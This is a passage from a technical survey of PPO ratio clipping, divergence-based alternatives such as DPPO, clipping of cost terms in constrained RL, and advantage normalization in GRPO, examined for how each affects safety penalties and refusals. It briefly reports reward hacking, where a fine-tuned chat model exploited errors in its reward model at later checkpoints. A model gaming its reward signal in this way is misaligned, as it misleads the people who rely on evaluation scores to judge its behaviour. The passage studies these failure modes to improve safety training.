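For a range of 0.8 to 1.2 this gives 0.2. Since total variation is half the average of |r − 1|, the true limit is even lower, at 0.1. The same condition also bounds KL. Ratios always average 1 under μ, so the worst case puts half the probability at a ratio of 0.8 and half at 1.2, and

KL(μ ‖ π) ≤ −½ · log(0.8 × 1.2) ≈ 0.020 nats

Wang's and Sun's results are compatible because Wang and colleagues limit the ratio of one sampled action, while Sun and colleagues limit the ratios of all actions.

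Language-model training falls far short of the stronger condition. Eight responses to a prompt sample at most eight different first tokens from the whole vocabulary. The responses then diverge, so most contexts have only one sampled token, and prompts outside the batch have none.

### What the robot-control experiments found

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups measured PPO's behavior on simulated robots, and all of them found ratios far outside the clipping range. With ε = 0.2, Wang and colleagues saw maximum ratios above 4 on almost all tasks, and on three tasks more than 30 per cent of ratios were out of range. Sun and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with ε = 0.1 and a learning rate that decayed to zero. The ratios still ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48, and they spread further as the number of passes over each batch increased.

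Engstrom and colleagues found the same violations, but the mean KL between successive policies stayed under control on both the training data and fresh data. A few extreme actions have little effect on a mean. In Wang and colleagues' runs, however, the maximum KL over sampled situations grew during training.

The studies disagree about how much clipping contributes. When Wang and colleagues widened ε to 0.6 or removed clipping, ratios and KL became much larger and the policies failed on all tasks. Engstrom and colleagues got good results without clipping:

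| Task | Mean reward with clipping | Mean reward without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,867 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,371 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 831 |

Learning rates probably explain much of the difference. Engstrom and colleagues tuned each version separately, and the best rates with clipping were 5 to 7.5 times higher than those without it. Wang and colleagues list a single rate of 0.0003 for these tasks, which is at least four times the rates that worked without clipping.

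Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, support this explanation. They removed ratio clipping, value clipping and gradient clipping, tuned the learning rate, and took 320 gradient steps on each batch. The mean KL stayed as well controlled as PPO's on all eight tasks. This result also held when they increased the number of passes over each batch from 10 to 20 and 30, although rewards fell. Beyond 30 passes, successive policies often diverged.

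They conclude that clipping mainly protects training from rare, extreme gradients. These become more common as π moves away from μ, because a few ratios grow very large and multiply the gradients of their samples. To test this, they replaced all three kinds of clipping with a robust average, which splits each batch into blocks and combines the blocks' gradients using a form of median. Training with the robust average came close to PPO's performance on seven of the eight tasks.

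ε alone does not determine the size of an update. With the same ε, the KL divergence can be small at one learning rate and large at another, and it can grow from small to large between ten passes and fifty. Anyone who needs a safety limit on the update therefore has to measure the divergence directly.

### Where the ratio misleads in language models

In Qi and colleagues' two-token example, ratio clipping lets a common token's probability fall from 0.99 to 0.80 but stops a rare token's probability from rising from 0.0001 to 0.01. Their replacement, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps PPO's one-sided mask but triggers it by divergence instead of the probability ratio. It removes a token's gradient when the token's probability is already moving in the favoured direction and the divergence D between μ and π exceeds δ.

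Computing D over the full vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version compares only the sampled token with all other tokens combined. Its total variation is then

D = |μ(y | s) − π(y | s)|

A second version uses the KL divergence between the same two-way splits. The experiments used thresholds of 0.15 or 0.2 for total variation and 0.05 for KL. The table gives the probability at which each rule removes the gradient.

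| Rule | Token at 0.99, pushed down | Token at 0.0001, pushed up |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.792 | 0.00012 |
| DPPO, TV, δ = 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| DPPO, TV, δ = 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| DPPO, KL, δ = 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

All the DPPO rules are far looser for the rare token, but they differ for the common one. The common token's fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19 of probability, which exceeds a threshold of 0.15 but not one of 0.2. With δ = 0.2, DPPO is never stricter than PPO's lower limit of 0.8, because the change in a token's probability is μ · |r − 1|, which cannot exceed |r − 1|. Any advantage over that lower limit at this threshold must therefore come from being more permissive. Only the KL version clearly tightens control over common tokens.

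These results imply that ratio clipping could let refusals weaken substantially over a few rounds of training, although no experiment here tested this. Suppose a model opens its answer to a dangerous request with "Sorry" 99 per cent of the time, and a flawed reward penalizes refusing. Clipping doesn't remove the downward push on "Sorry" until its probability falls to 79.2 per cent, by which point other openings have risen from 1 per cent to nearly 21 per cent. If four rounds of training each went as far as the limit, the probability of "Sorry" would fall to 41 per cent.

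Clipping the compliant openings would not prevent this. PPO removes the upward push on "Sure" once its probability has risen by 20 per cent, but any probability that "Sorry" loses must still go to other openings. DPPO's KL version would remove the downward push on "Sorry" when its probability reaches 0.92, at which point the other openings together have 8 per cent.

The rare token poses the opposite risk. If an opening with a probability of 0.0001 leads to harmful answers that earn high reward, DPPO with δ = 0.2 would keep pushing its probability up until it reached 0.2, whereas ratio clipping would stop pushing at 0.00012. In one round, the increase would normally be much smaller than DPPO allows, but because of the learning rates people use for language models, not because of DPPO's limit.

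Ratios in language models are also noisy. Many training systems generate responses in a fast inference engine and compute gradients in a separate program. Because of small numerical differences, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Qi and colleagues measured this mismatch in a 30-billion-parameter model and found that it made the ratios of rare tokens highly volatile, while total variation stayed stable. So PPO may clip a rare token because of numerical error alone.

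Some trainers avoid this noise by recomputing μ's probabilities in the training program and clipping relative to those. The mask then doesn't reflect the mismatch. In Qi and colleagues' tests, training collapsed under this method, and a stable version of DPPO also collapsed when switched to recomputed probabilities.

### How response length weakens the guarantee

TRPO's original bound does not apply to language models in its usual form, because they are normally trained without discounting. At γ = 1 its penalty is infinite. Qi and colleagues derive two replacements for responses of up to T tokens with rewards no larger than ξ in absolute value:

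J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L − 2ξ · T(T − 1) · D_max²

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L − 4ξ · D_sum

Here L is the improvement estimated from μ's data, D_max is the largest total variation at any token in any context, and D_sum is the total variation summed over a response's tokens, then averaged over responses.

The factor T(T − 1) appears because a change to one token also changes the context for every token after it. The error at position t is at most proportional to the product of D_max, for the change at that token, and (T − t) · D_max, for the changes in the rest of the response. Summing T − t over all positions gives T(T − 1)/2.

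For long responses the first bound is very demanding. L cannot exceed 2ξ · T · D_max, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if

D_max < 1/(T − 1)

That is 0.002 for a 500-token response and 0.00006 for one of 16,384 tokens, the maximum length in three of the paper's five large experiments. DPPO's threshold of 0.2 is about 100 times the first figure and more than 3,000 times the second.

The second bound's penalty grows only with the total change, so the bound is much tighter when the change is concentrated in a few tokens. If one token in a 500-token response moves by 0.1, the others don't change and ξ = 1, the second bound subtracts 0.4 and the first subtracts 4,990. The second bound limits how much worse the policy can become, but it can never guarantee an improvement, because L is at most 2ξ · D_sum and the bound subtracts 4ξ · D_sum.

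The theory therefore supports keeping total variation small, but only experiments can justify 0.15 or 0.2 as the edge of a trust region.

### Experiments on language models

Qi and colleagues first tested stability on 1,460 maths problems that the starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100 per cent. Each batch had eight responses to each of 64 problems, and the trainer took four gradient steps on it. Two methods without a mask collapsed, while DPPO stayed stable and reached nearly perfect scores. The learning rate was very low, but unlike in the robot experiments, this was not enough to prevent collapse, because the mismatch between the two engines grew during training.

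They then looked for the smallest mask that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to block updates on tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. The blocked updates made up at most 0.5 per cent of the total. A looser threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse.

This result shows that language model training needs some limit on how far it lowers the probability of common tokens. It is weaker evidence against ratio clipping, because PPO's lower limit of 0.8 would block all of these updates too, provided the ratio is computed from the inference engine's probabilities. A token whose probability has fallen by at least 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5.

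The evidence that ratio clipping is too strict with rare tokens is stronger. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15. Removing the clip for tokens below 0.1 made learning substantially faster. Both limits mattered:

- **Removing only the upper limit** kept the model's outputs varied but brought little gain in speed.
- **Removing only the lower limit** made early learning much faster, but performance later dropped as the outputs lost their variety.
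- **Removing both** gave fast and stable learning.

In a separate run with a larger model, the most frequently clipped tokens included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", which often mark steps in an argument.

In five larger experiments on competition maths, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished with better results each time. GRPO used ratio clipping with a raised upper limit of 1.27, and its training collapsed in one of the five. Most runs of DPPO's total-variation version used δ = 0.2, which is no stricter than PPO's lower limit. That version is therefore more likely to have succeeded because it learned better from rare tokens than because it controlled common ones more tightly.

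### How the replacements compare

Replacements for ratio clipping differ in what they measure and in what happens once the policy passes the limit.

| Method | What it measures | What happens past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Sampled token's ratio | The token's push stops |
| DPPO | Sampled token's change in probability, or a two-way KL | The token's push stops |
| Truly PPO | KL over all actions in the situation | A KL penalty pulls back |
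| Simple Policy Optimization | Sampled token's ratio | A quadratic penalty pulls back |
| Early Stopping Policy Optimization | Average of \|r − 1\| over sampled data | All training on the batch stops |

DPPO measures divergence better than PPO does, but it also lacks a restoring force, so updates on other tokens can still push a masked token further outside the trust region. Its simplest version, like PPO, measures only the sampled token. If "Well" is sampled and its probability stays at 0.1 while that of "Sorry" falls to 0, the measured divergence is zero. A more detailed version tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately and would detect the change. Those tokens held 99.4 per cent of the probability at the start of one run and 99.9 per cent after 100 steps. The two versions performed about equally well on maths, but that comparison did not test whether a rare or unsampled refusal survived.

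Truly PPO, Wang and colleagues' method, subtracts a multiple of the KL from the objective once the KL exceeds δ and the token has moved in the favoured direction. The reward term still pushes the policy away, so the policy returns to the trust region only if the penalty outweighs that push. Truly PPO had a lower maximum KL than PPO. Its average reward was higher on Walker2d (4,085 against 3,276) and Hopper (3,264 against 2,849), but slightly lower on Swimmer (94 against 100).

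Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) adds a restoring force without computing a KL. Its objective for each sample is

r · A − |A| · (r − 1)² / (2ε)

The slope of the objective with respect to r is A − |A| · (r − 1)/ε. It reaches zero at r = 1 + ε for a positive advantage and at r = 1 − ε for a negative one, then changes sign. The gradient from each sample therefore moves its ratio toward the edge of the range from either side. Xie and colleagues report better results than with PPO, particularly for large, deep networks.

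For language models, though, SPO's penalty would make the problem with rare tokens worse. At a ratio of 100 and ε = 0.2, the slope is −494 times the advantage, so a rare token that had gained less than 1 per cent of the total probability would produce a huge gradient pulling it back. With mismatched engines, part of that ratio could be numerical error. The common token falling from 0.99 would still reach 0.792 before its gradient became zero, as in PPO.

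Early Stopping Policy Optimization, from Sun and colleagues, removes clipping and checks the average of |r − 1| after each pass over the data. It stops training on that batch once the average exceeds 0.25, which corresponds to a total variation of 0.125. Because all gradients stop together, no sample can keep pushing another sample's ratio outwards. The policy can still overshoot within a pass, and a large change in a rare situation may barely affect the average. The method clearly outperformed PPO on four robot tasks. Adding a similar stopping rule based on KL to ordinary PPO also helped on several tasks and kept its ratios within bounds.

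Of these methods, only DPPO has reported results on general alignment tasks. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward model and scored it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's. After correction for answer length, the win rate rose from 59.4 per cent to 77.1 per cent with GRPO and 80.9 per cent with DPPO.

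These scores come from step 150, when the average learned reward was 36.7 for GRPO and 51.3 for DPPO. By step 450 the rewards rose to 45.2 and 70.3, but later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues attribute this drop to reward hacking. A better limit on each step helped the policy optimize the reward model, including its errors, more quickly, but did not limit the policy's total drift from the reference.

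## Can clipping silence the signal against harmful behaviour?

PPO's clipped objective handles one signal, reward. A harm constraint adds a second, cost, and a trainer can clip the two together or separately. With either method, if a harmful action has become more likely and its cost outweighs its reward, the objective still pushes its probability down. Using a minimum instead of a maximum in the cost term is enough to remove that push. Both methods also limit how far one round of training can suppress a harmful token, and loosening that limit has its own risks.

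### One clip or two

The combined version first merges the reward advantage A_R and the cost advantage A_C, then clips the result:

maximize the average of min( r · A, clip(r) · A ), where A = A_R − λ · A_C

The separate version clips each signal and then subtracts:

maximize the average of min( r · A_R, clip(r) · A_R ) − λ · max( r · A_C, clip(r) · A_C )

The clipping range here is 0.8 to 1.2. At r = 1 the two versions have the same gradient, so the choice makes no difference if the trainer takes only one step per batch.

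Suppose a token helps with a dubious request. Its reward advantage is 2, its cost advantage is 1, λ is 1, and earlier steps have raised its ratio to 1.3.

- **Without clipping**, the objective is 2r − r = r. Its slope is +1, so the written Lagrangian favours making the token still more likely.
- **With a combined clip**, the advantage is 1 and the objective is min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2, so there is no gradient.
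- **With separate clips**, the reward term is stuck at 2.4 while the cost term is still 1.3 and rising with r. The slope is −1, which pulls the token back.

The separate version therefore enforces the constraint more strongly than the written Lagrangian. But once the ratio falls below 1.2, the reward term becomes active again and returns the slope to +1. The ratio settles near 1.2, so the harmful token's probability can still rise by about 20 per cent in every round. Only a multiplier above 2 would reverse this rise.

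When the reward and cost advantages have opposite signs, both terms change the action's probability in the same direction, and the two versions agree exactly. They differ only when the signs match, which happens when an action is both more rewarding and more harmful than average, or both less rewarding and less harmful. The table gives the slope for these cases, with λ = 1. A positive slope makes the action more likely.

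| Action (A_R, A_C) | No clipping | Ratio 1.3, combined | Ratio 1.3, separate | Ratio 0.7, combined | Ratio 0.7, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, reward dominates (2, 1) | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful, cost dominates (1, 2) | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Refusal, reward dominates (−2, −1) | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Refusal, cost dominates (−1, −2) | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +2 |

The combined clip either keeps the written slope or sets it to zero, while separate clips can also reverse it. When the ratio is above the clipping range, separate clips keep only the downward push, and when it is below the range, they keep only the upward push, whichever signal it comes from. This pull back towards the range sometimes works against safety. In the second row, the reward pushes the probability of a harmful action back up after its ratio has fallen to 0.7. In the last row, the reward pushes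 down the probability of a refusal that the Lagrangian would make more likely.

A third version clips the reward and leaves the cost unclipped. The cost gradient then never disappears, but nothing limits how far the penalty can push a token's probability within a round. For the harmful action in the second row, the slope at a ratio of 0.7 would still be −1.

These results follow from the formulas. No experiment described here compares the versions on a safety task with everything else held fixed.

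### Why the cost needs a maximum

Clipping should make the objective pessimistic, so that a change outside the range never looks better than it would without clipping. For reward, the pessimistic value is the lower of the two branches. For cost, it is the higher. The algebra gives the same answer, because subtracting a maximum is the same as adding the minimum of the negated terms:

−λ · max( r · A_C, clip(r) · A_C ) = min( r · (−λA_C), clip(r) · (−λA_C) )

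The right-hand side is PPO's ordinary objective with −λA_C as the advantage.

If a programmer copies the minimum from the reward term into the cost term, the mask is exactly inverted:

| Cost advantage and ratio | With the maximum | With the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Costly action, ratio 1.3 | Pulls down | No gradient |
| Costly action, ratio 0.7 | No gradient | Pulls down |
| Safer action, ratio 1.3 | No gradient | Pushes up |
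| Safer action, ratio 0.7 | Pushes up | No gradient |

The penalty vanishes where a costly action has become more likely, but continues without limit where the action has already become rare. Raising the multiplier doesn't help in the first case, because any multiplier times zero is zero. The error is also hard to notice because the two formulas are identical inside the clipping range, so the cost may still fall during training.

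P3O penalizes only the excess over the limit, so the same mistake of using the minimum instead of the maximum can remove the penalty for the whole batch. Suppose a harmful opening and a safe one each start at a probability of 0.5, with cost advantages of 1 and −1, and an update moves them to 0.75 and 0.25. The estimated cost rises by (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. The maximum also gives 0.5, but the minimum gives (1.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.2. If the policy started 0.3 below its limit in the same units, it is now 0.2 above. With the minimum, it appears to be 0.1 below, so the penalty is zero.

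The published equations for one method of fine-tuning language models with separate reward and cost models contain this mistake, taking the minimum in both the reward and cost terms. The code may differ from the equations, but a programmer can check it with one artificial sample. With a reward advantage of 0, a cost advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.3, the gradient step should lower the ratio. If the code clips the cost term, the same sample at a ratio of 0.7 should produce no gradient.

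### Which version do methods and libraries use?

All three versions are in use, sometimes under the same name. OmniSafe's source code for PPO-Lagrangian merges the two signals into (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ), as does its companion library, SafePO. The OmniSafe manual page described earlier instead gives a version that clips the reward but not the cost, as does the PPO-Lagrangian baseline that Zhang, Vuong and Ross describe for FOCOPS. Two papers that report results for "PPO-Lagrangian" may therefore have tested different algorithms.

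Girgis and colleagues also merge the signals into one advantage, as does *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which turns violations of rules written in temporal logic into costs. Zhang and Yu's convergence proof treats clipping as a bias in the Lagrangian's gradient and shows that training approaches a neighbourhood of a stationary point. The neighbourhood grows with the bias, and the bound also contains a term that depends on the largest possible gradient and doesn't shrink with more training, so the neighbourhood need not be small. The experiments don't settle the question either. In one of the two test environments, the reported multipliers were at most 0.0048, so cost had almost no weight in the signal that PPO clipped unless the cost advantages were very large.

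P3O, from Zhang, Shen and colleagues, clips the reward and cost signals separately and correctly takes the maximum for cost. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does the same in a method for robots that adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. As printed, that penalty applies to the clipped cost estimate alone and omits the measured excess over the limit. With normalized advantages, the estimate is about zero at the start of each round, so the quadratic term has almost no gradient, however unsafe the policy is. Until the estimate rises, the multiplier term must supply nearly all the gradient for reducing cost.

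Two papers also seem to have misprinted signs, which anyone who copies their formulas needs to correct. Ding, Gao and colleagues define their clipped reward term with a minus sign and then maximize it, which taken literally would train the robot to get less reward. Zhang, Vuong and Ross subtract the cost term of PPO-Lagrangian in their main text but add it in their appendix.

FSRL, another open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, clips only the reward term. It offers an optional "dual clip", which removes the gradient of a sample with a negative reward advantage once its ratio exceeds a second, higher limit. This prevents very large ratios from producing very large gradients. If the dual clip were applied to a combined advantage, it would remove the penalty in the worst cases, where a harmful token's probability had risen so much that its ratio exceeded the second limit. FSRL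 avoids this because its dual clip acts only on the reward term.

FOCOPS can similarly remove the cost signal when it skips situations where the policy has moved too far (a KL above 0.02 in the speed-limit experiments). Skipping a situation removes its reward gradient, its cost gradient and the KL term that would pull the policy back. If the policy has moved towards harm in that situation, that sample does nothing to correct it until the next round.

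### How fast can a penalty suppress a harmful token?

With a lower limit of 0.8, clipping stops rewarding further suppression of a sampled harmful token once the token's probability has fallen by a fifth. If each round stops exactly there, reducing the probability of a harmful opening from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes 18 rounds. With a lower limit of 0.72, it would take 12.

This limit is no stricter than ratio clipping in general, and it applies to each token, not to the whole response. If the probability of every token in a 20-token response falls by a fifth, the response becomes almost 99 per cent less likely in one round. But this mostly makes that wording rarer. The limit of a fifth matters more if the overall rate of harm depends on a single early choice, as it may, such as whether the model opens with "Sure" or "Sorry".

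The version of clipping affects how firm the limit is. With a combined clip, the harmful token has no gradient of its own once its probability ratio falls below 0.8, though updates from other tokens can still move the ratio either way. With separate clips, any positive reward advantage pushes the ratio back up towards 0.8. With an unclipped cost, the penalty keeps pushing the ratio down for as long as training continues on the same data.

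### What happens when the lower limit is loose

The main experiment on loose clipping ended in collapse, so loosening the clipping range to suppress harmful behaviour faster may be risky. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) generated a large set of responses from one frozen sampling policy and then took 1,024 updates on it, instead of the typical four. With the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removed more and more of the gradient and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, which has no effective lower limit, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

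Shortly before the collapse, the average probability ratio for tokens with negative advantages dropped sharply, while in stable runs it stayed close to 1. Training had repeatedly lowered the probability of the kinds of low-scoring responses that the frozen policy produced, until some of their tokens had less than a ten-thousandth of their original probability.

Tian and colleagues then removed different parts of these responses from the update to find out which part did the damage:

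| Removed from the update | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
| Only the extremely suppressed tokens | Collapse |
| The other tokens after the first extremely suppressed one | Stable |
| Everything after the first extremely suppressed token | Stable |
| The whole response | Stable |

Most of the damage comes from the ordinary tokens that follow an opening such as "Sure". Suppose training has cut the probability of "Sure" to a ten-thousandth of its original value. The current model then almost never reaches the tokens that followed it in the old response. A full correction would multiply the gradients of those tokens by the probability ratio of everything before them, which is at most about 0.0001 here. GRPO uses only each token's own ratio, which may be close to 1, so it keeps lowering the probability of those tokens at nearly full strength. "Sure" itself does little further harm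 because its tiny ratio already shrinks its gradient.

This qualifies Qi and colleagues' finding that blocking the suppressed tokens themselves was enough to prevent a collapse. Their mask applied once a token's probability had fallen by 0.5, which was probably early enough that the model could still reach the text that followed.

The resulting method, Mu-GRPO, keeps the loose clipping range but discards a whole low-scoring response once any of its tokens becomes extremely suppressed. On a 7-billion-parameter maths model, its average accuracy was 48.0 per cent, compared with 47.3 per cent for standard GRPO and 41.8 per cent for 1,024 updates with ordinary clipping. Mu-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and took about two-thirds as long to train on average.

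All of these experiments used maths or coding tasks, but a harm penalty would create similar conditions because it gives harmful responses negative advantages. Discarding whole responses could then remove the penalty. If one word late in a harmful response became extremely unlikely, the method would also drop the gradient on the opening "Sure", even if the model still chose that opening half the time. Discarding only what follows the unlikely word would keep the penalty on the opening, and it was also stable in the maths experiments. It therefore looks like the better choice for safety training, though nobody has tested it there.

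The risk from loose clipping depends on how old the data become. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, took only four updates per batch and removed clipping. Training stayed stable, and average accuracy on maths was 44.95 per cent, compared with 44.99 per cent with clipping.

### How the two limits affect variety

The clipping limits also affect entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. When entropy collapses, the model gives nearly the same answer every time. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it.

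Both clipping limits act mainly on rare tokens, because language models usually have one dominant next token. In one model, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 in 78 per cent of contexts before training and 92 per cent after 360 steps. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.95 and an alternative has 0.05. If the top token rises to 0.965, its ratio of new to old probability is still close to 1, but the alternative falls to 0.035, a ratio of 0.7. The lower limit then stops training from pushing the alternative down further. If the top token instead falls to 0.935, the alternative's ratio is 1.3, and the upper limit stops training from pushing it up further.

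Park and colleagues proved the result for a simplified model. They also tested it on a real model by making identical copies partway through training and changing only the clipping in the next update. The upper limit lowered entropy by more than twice as much as the lower limit raised it. Jin and colleagues found a consistent pattern over full training runs, using a model that started with an entropy of about 0.37.

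| Clipping range | Entropy after training |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 1.20 (default) | 0.018 |
| 0.72 to 1.20 (looser lower limit) | 0.016 |
| 0.88 to 1.20 (tighter lower limit) | 0.047 |
| 0.80 to 1.28 (looser upper limit) | 0.539 |
| No clipping | 0.067 |

Loosening the lower limit reduced entropy, even though negative advantages usually raise it. When Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages, entropy rose to 0.88. Most sampled tokens are common, and lowering their probability spreads it to the alternatives. A looser lower limit allows extra updates on tokens that have already lost probability. These are mostly rare, so lowering them further concentrates probability on the common tokens. A harm penalty could therefore raise entropy while the harmful behaviour is common and reduce it once the behaviour is rare.

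The evidence that clipping hurts performance is mixed. When Park and colleagues removed the lower clipping limit in training a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of maths problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 53.5 to 50.2 per cent, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Removing the upper limit raised the share to 58.5 per cent.

Neither group measured refusals or harmful answers. A looser upper limit could help or hurt safety, because rare refusals reinforced by the penalty would become more common faster, but so would rare harmful openings reinforced by a flawed reward.

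## Does normalizing advantages cancel the weight placed on a constraint?

The trainer turns rewards and costs into advantages before ratio clipping, and normalizing those advantages can change how much a constraint counts, depending on the order of operations. If the trainer combines reward and cost before normalizing, the multiplier still sets the intended trade-off within each prompt but may not do so across a batch of prompts. If the trainer normalizes reward and cost separately and then combines them, the multiplier still affects the update, but it sets a different trade-off from the one in the written Lagrangian.

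### Two orders of operation

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt. Within one group, let σ_R and σ_C be the standard deviations of reward and cost, and let Z_R and Z_C be the standardized signals:

Z_R = (R − mean R) / σ_R and Z_C = (C − mean C) / σ_C

A trainer that combines first computes a single score and then standardizes it:

S = R − λC, then A = (S − mean S) / σ_S

A trainer that normalizes first standardizes each signal and then applies the multiplier:

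A = Z_R − λ · Z_C

Girgis and colleagues compare the two in their work on Constrained GRPO, a Lagrangian version of GRPO that normalizes first. To put both orders in the same terms, they replace R − mean R by σ_R · Z_R, and do the same for cost. Combining first then gives

A = (σ_R / σ_S) · Z_R − (λσ_C / σ_S) · Z_C

The effective multiplier is therefore λσ_C / σ_S, the set multiplier times the cost deviation over the combined deviation. The combined deviation itself depends on λ:

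σ_S² = σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λ · Cov(R, C)

In the earlier group of four responses, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, only the first response has a cost, which is 1, and λ = 0.5. The standard deviations are 0.5 for reward, 0.433 for cost and 0.415 for the combined score. Combining reward and cost before normalizing gives normalized reward a weight of 1.21 and normalized cost a weight of 0.52, while normalizing each first gives them weights of 1 and 0.5. The first response, which is the harmful one, has an advantage of 0.30 when the scores are combined first and 0.13 when they are normalized first.

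Girgis and colleagues treat the gap between λ and the effective multiplier as a distortion. Within one group, though, it distorts nothing in the written objective. Let N_R and N_C be the gradients that reward and cost would produce in this group without any division. Combining first produces the update

(N_R − λN_C) / σ_S

Since σ_S is a single number for the whole group, it changes the length of this update but not its direction, which is the same as the plain Lagrangian's. With only one training prompt, combining reward and cost before normalizing would preserve the trade-off between them exactly.

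### Each prompt has its own denominator

A batch contains many prompts, and the trainer divides each group's update by that group's own σ_S. In the small problem from earlier, helping with an ordinary request earns a reward of 1. Helping with a dubious request earns a reward of 2 and has a cost of 1, so its score is 2 − λ, while a refusal scores 0. Suppose two of four responses to the dubious request help. The table gives their advantage.

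| λ | Plain Lagrangian | Combine first | Normalize first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.0 |
| 1.9 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2.1 | −0.05 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 10 | −4.00 | −1 | −9.0 |

If we combine first, dividing by σ_S keeps only the sign of 2 − λ, so the model gets a full-strength push towards helping at λ = 1.9 and a full-strength push towards refusing at λ = 2.1. Raising λ from 2.1 to 10 makes the plain Lagrangian's push 80 times as large, but has no effect after normalization. The balance between the two requests doesn't change either, because helpful answers to the ordinary request have an advantage of 1 throughout.

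Real groups usually behave less abruptly, because some differences in reward have nothing to do with cost and keep σ_S away from zero. But two limits remain:

- **A high multiplier saturates.** As λ grows, σ_S approaches λσ_C, and the advantage approaches −Z_C. A group's push against harm can't grow beyond that, while groups without violations still push for reward at full strength.
- **A low multiplier may not weaken the penalty.** If all responses in a group earn the same reward, the advantage is −Z_C for any positive λ, however small.

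Combining first can therefore under-enforce or over-enforce a constraint, depending on how reward and cost vary across the batch.

### The sensitivity theorem

Girgis and colleagues derive how the update g responds to a small change in a multiplier when the trainer combines first. For an ordinary multiplier and one sampled group, ignoring ratio clipping, the result is

∂g/∂λ = −N_C / σ_S + (N_R − λN_C) · Cov(S, C) / σ_S³

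The first term strengthens the push against cost, as intended. The second rescales the whole update, including its push for reward, because λ also changes the denominator. While harmful responses still score above average, raising λ brings the scores closer together and makes the whole update larger. Once they score below average, raising λ spreads the scores out and makes the update smaller.

In the group of four responses above, the change in the denominator alone strengthens the reward's push by about 1.3 per cent when λ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and weakens it by about 5 per cent when λ rises from 2 to 2.1. For the dubious request in the table, the two terms cancel exactly at every λ except 2, so the advantage stays at 1 or −1.

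The published theorem is slightly more complicated, because Constrained GRPO makes the weights on reward and costs add up to one. It sets each weight through an unrestricted number z, called a logit, and raising one logit lowers all the other weights:

∂g/∂z_k = λ_k · (∂g/∂λ_k − Σ λ_j · ∂g/∂λ_j)

The effect of a constraint's logit is the constraint's weight times the difference between its own sensitivity and the weighted sum of all the sensitivities. When the trainer combines first, that sum is always zero, because doubling every weight doubles both the combined gradient and σ_S and so leaves the update unchanged. The shared denominator is then the only source of interference between constraints, whereas Girgis and colleagues also count the shared sum.

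They also conclude that raising one multiplier changes how much the reward and the other constraints contribute relative to one another. This is true across a batch, because a change in λ rescales some prompts more than others, but not within a group, where the reward and every other constraint scale by the same factor.

### Normalizing first sets a different trade-off

When the trainer normalizes first, the update from one group is

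N_R / σ_R − λN_C / σ_C

This has the same direction as N_R − λ(σ_R / σ_C)N_C, so the weight on raw cost is λσ_R / σ_C. For the dubious request, σ_R is 1 and σ_C is 0.5, which doubles the weight to 2λ. Cost therefore outweighs reward once λ passes 1, whereas under the written Lagrangian λ would have to pass 2. If λ were fixed at 1.5, the written objective would favour helping, but the trainer would teach the model to refuse.

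A Lagrangian method can adjust to a constant rescaling, but σ_R / σ_C varies by prompt, so no single λ reproduces the written objective across a batch. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, so the case for it depends on experiments. They argue that it gives a more stable learning signal because a change in λ has a predictable effect on the standardized signals.

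If each reward is normalized separately, the multiplier has to be applied afterward. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) standardize every reward within its group and add the results with equal weights. They prove that multiplying any reward by a positive number leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. This helps when reward models use arbitrary scales, but it would cancel a multiplier built into the cost signal. Standardizing −λC gives −Z_C whether λ is 0.01 or 100. For the same reason, scoring violations of a serious rule as 10 and violations of a minor rule as 1 has no effect if the trainer standardizes the two sets of scores separately.

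*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by applying the weights after standardizing each reward, then normalizing the weighted sum over the whole batch. This last step divides by the same number for all prompts, so it keeps the advantages at a similar size without changing the trade-off. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a search agent, both use GDPO.

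### When is it right to divide by the deviation?

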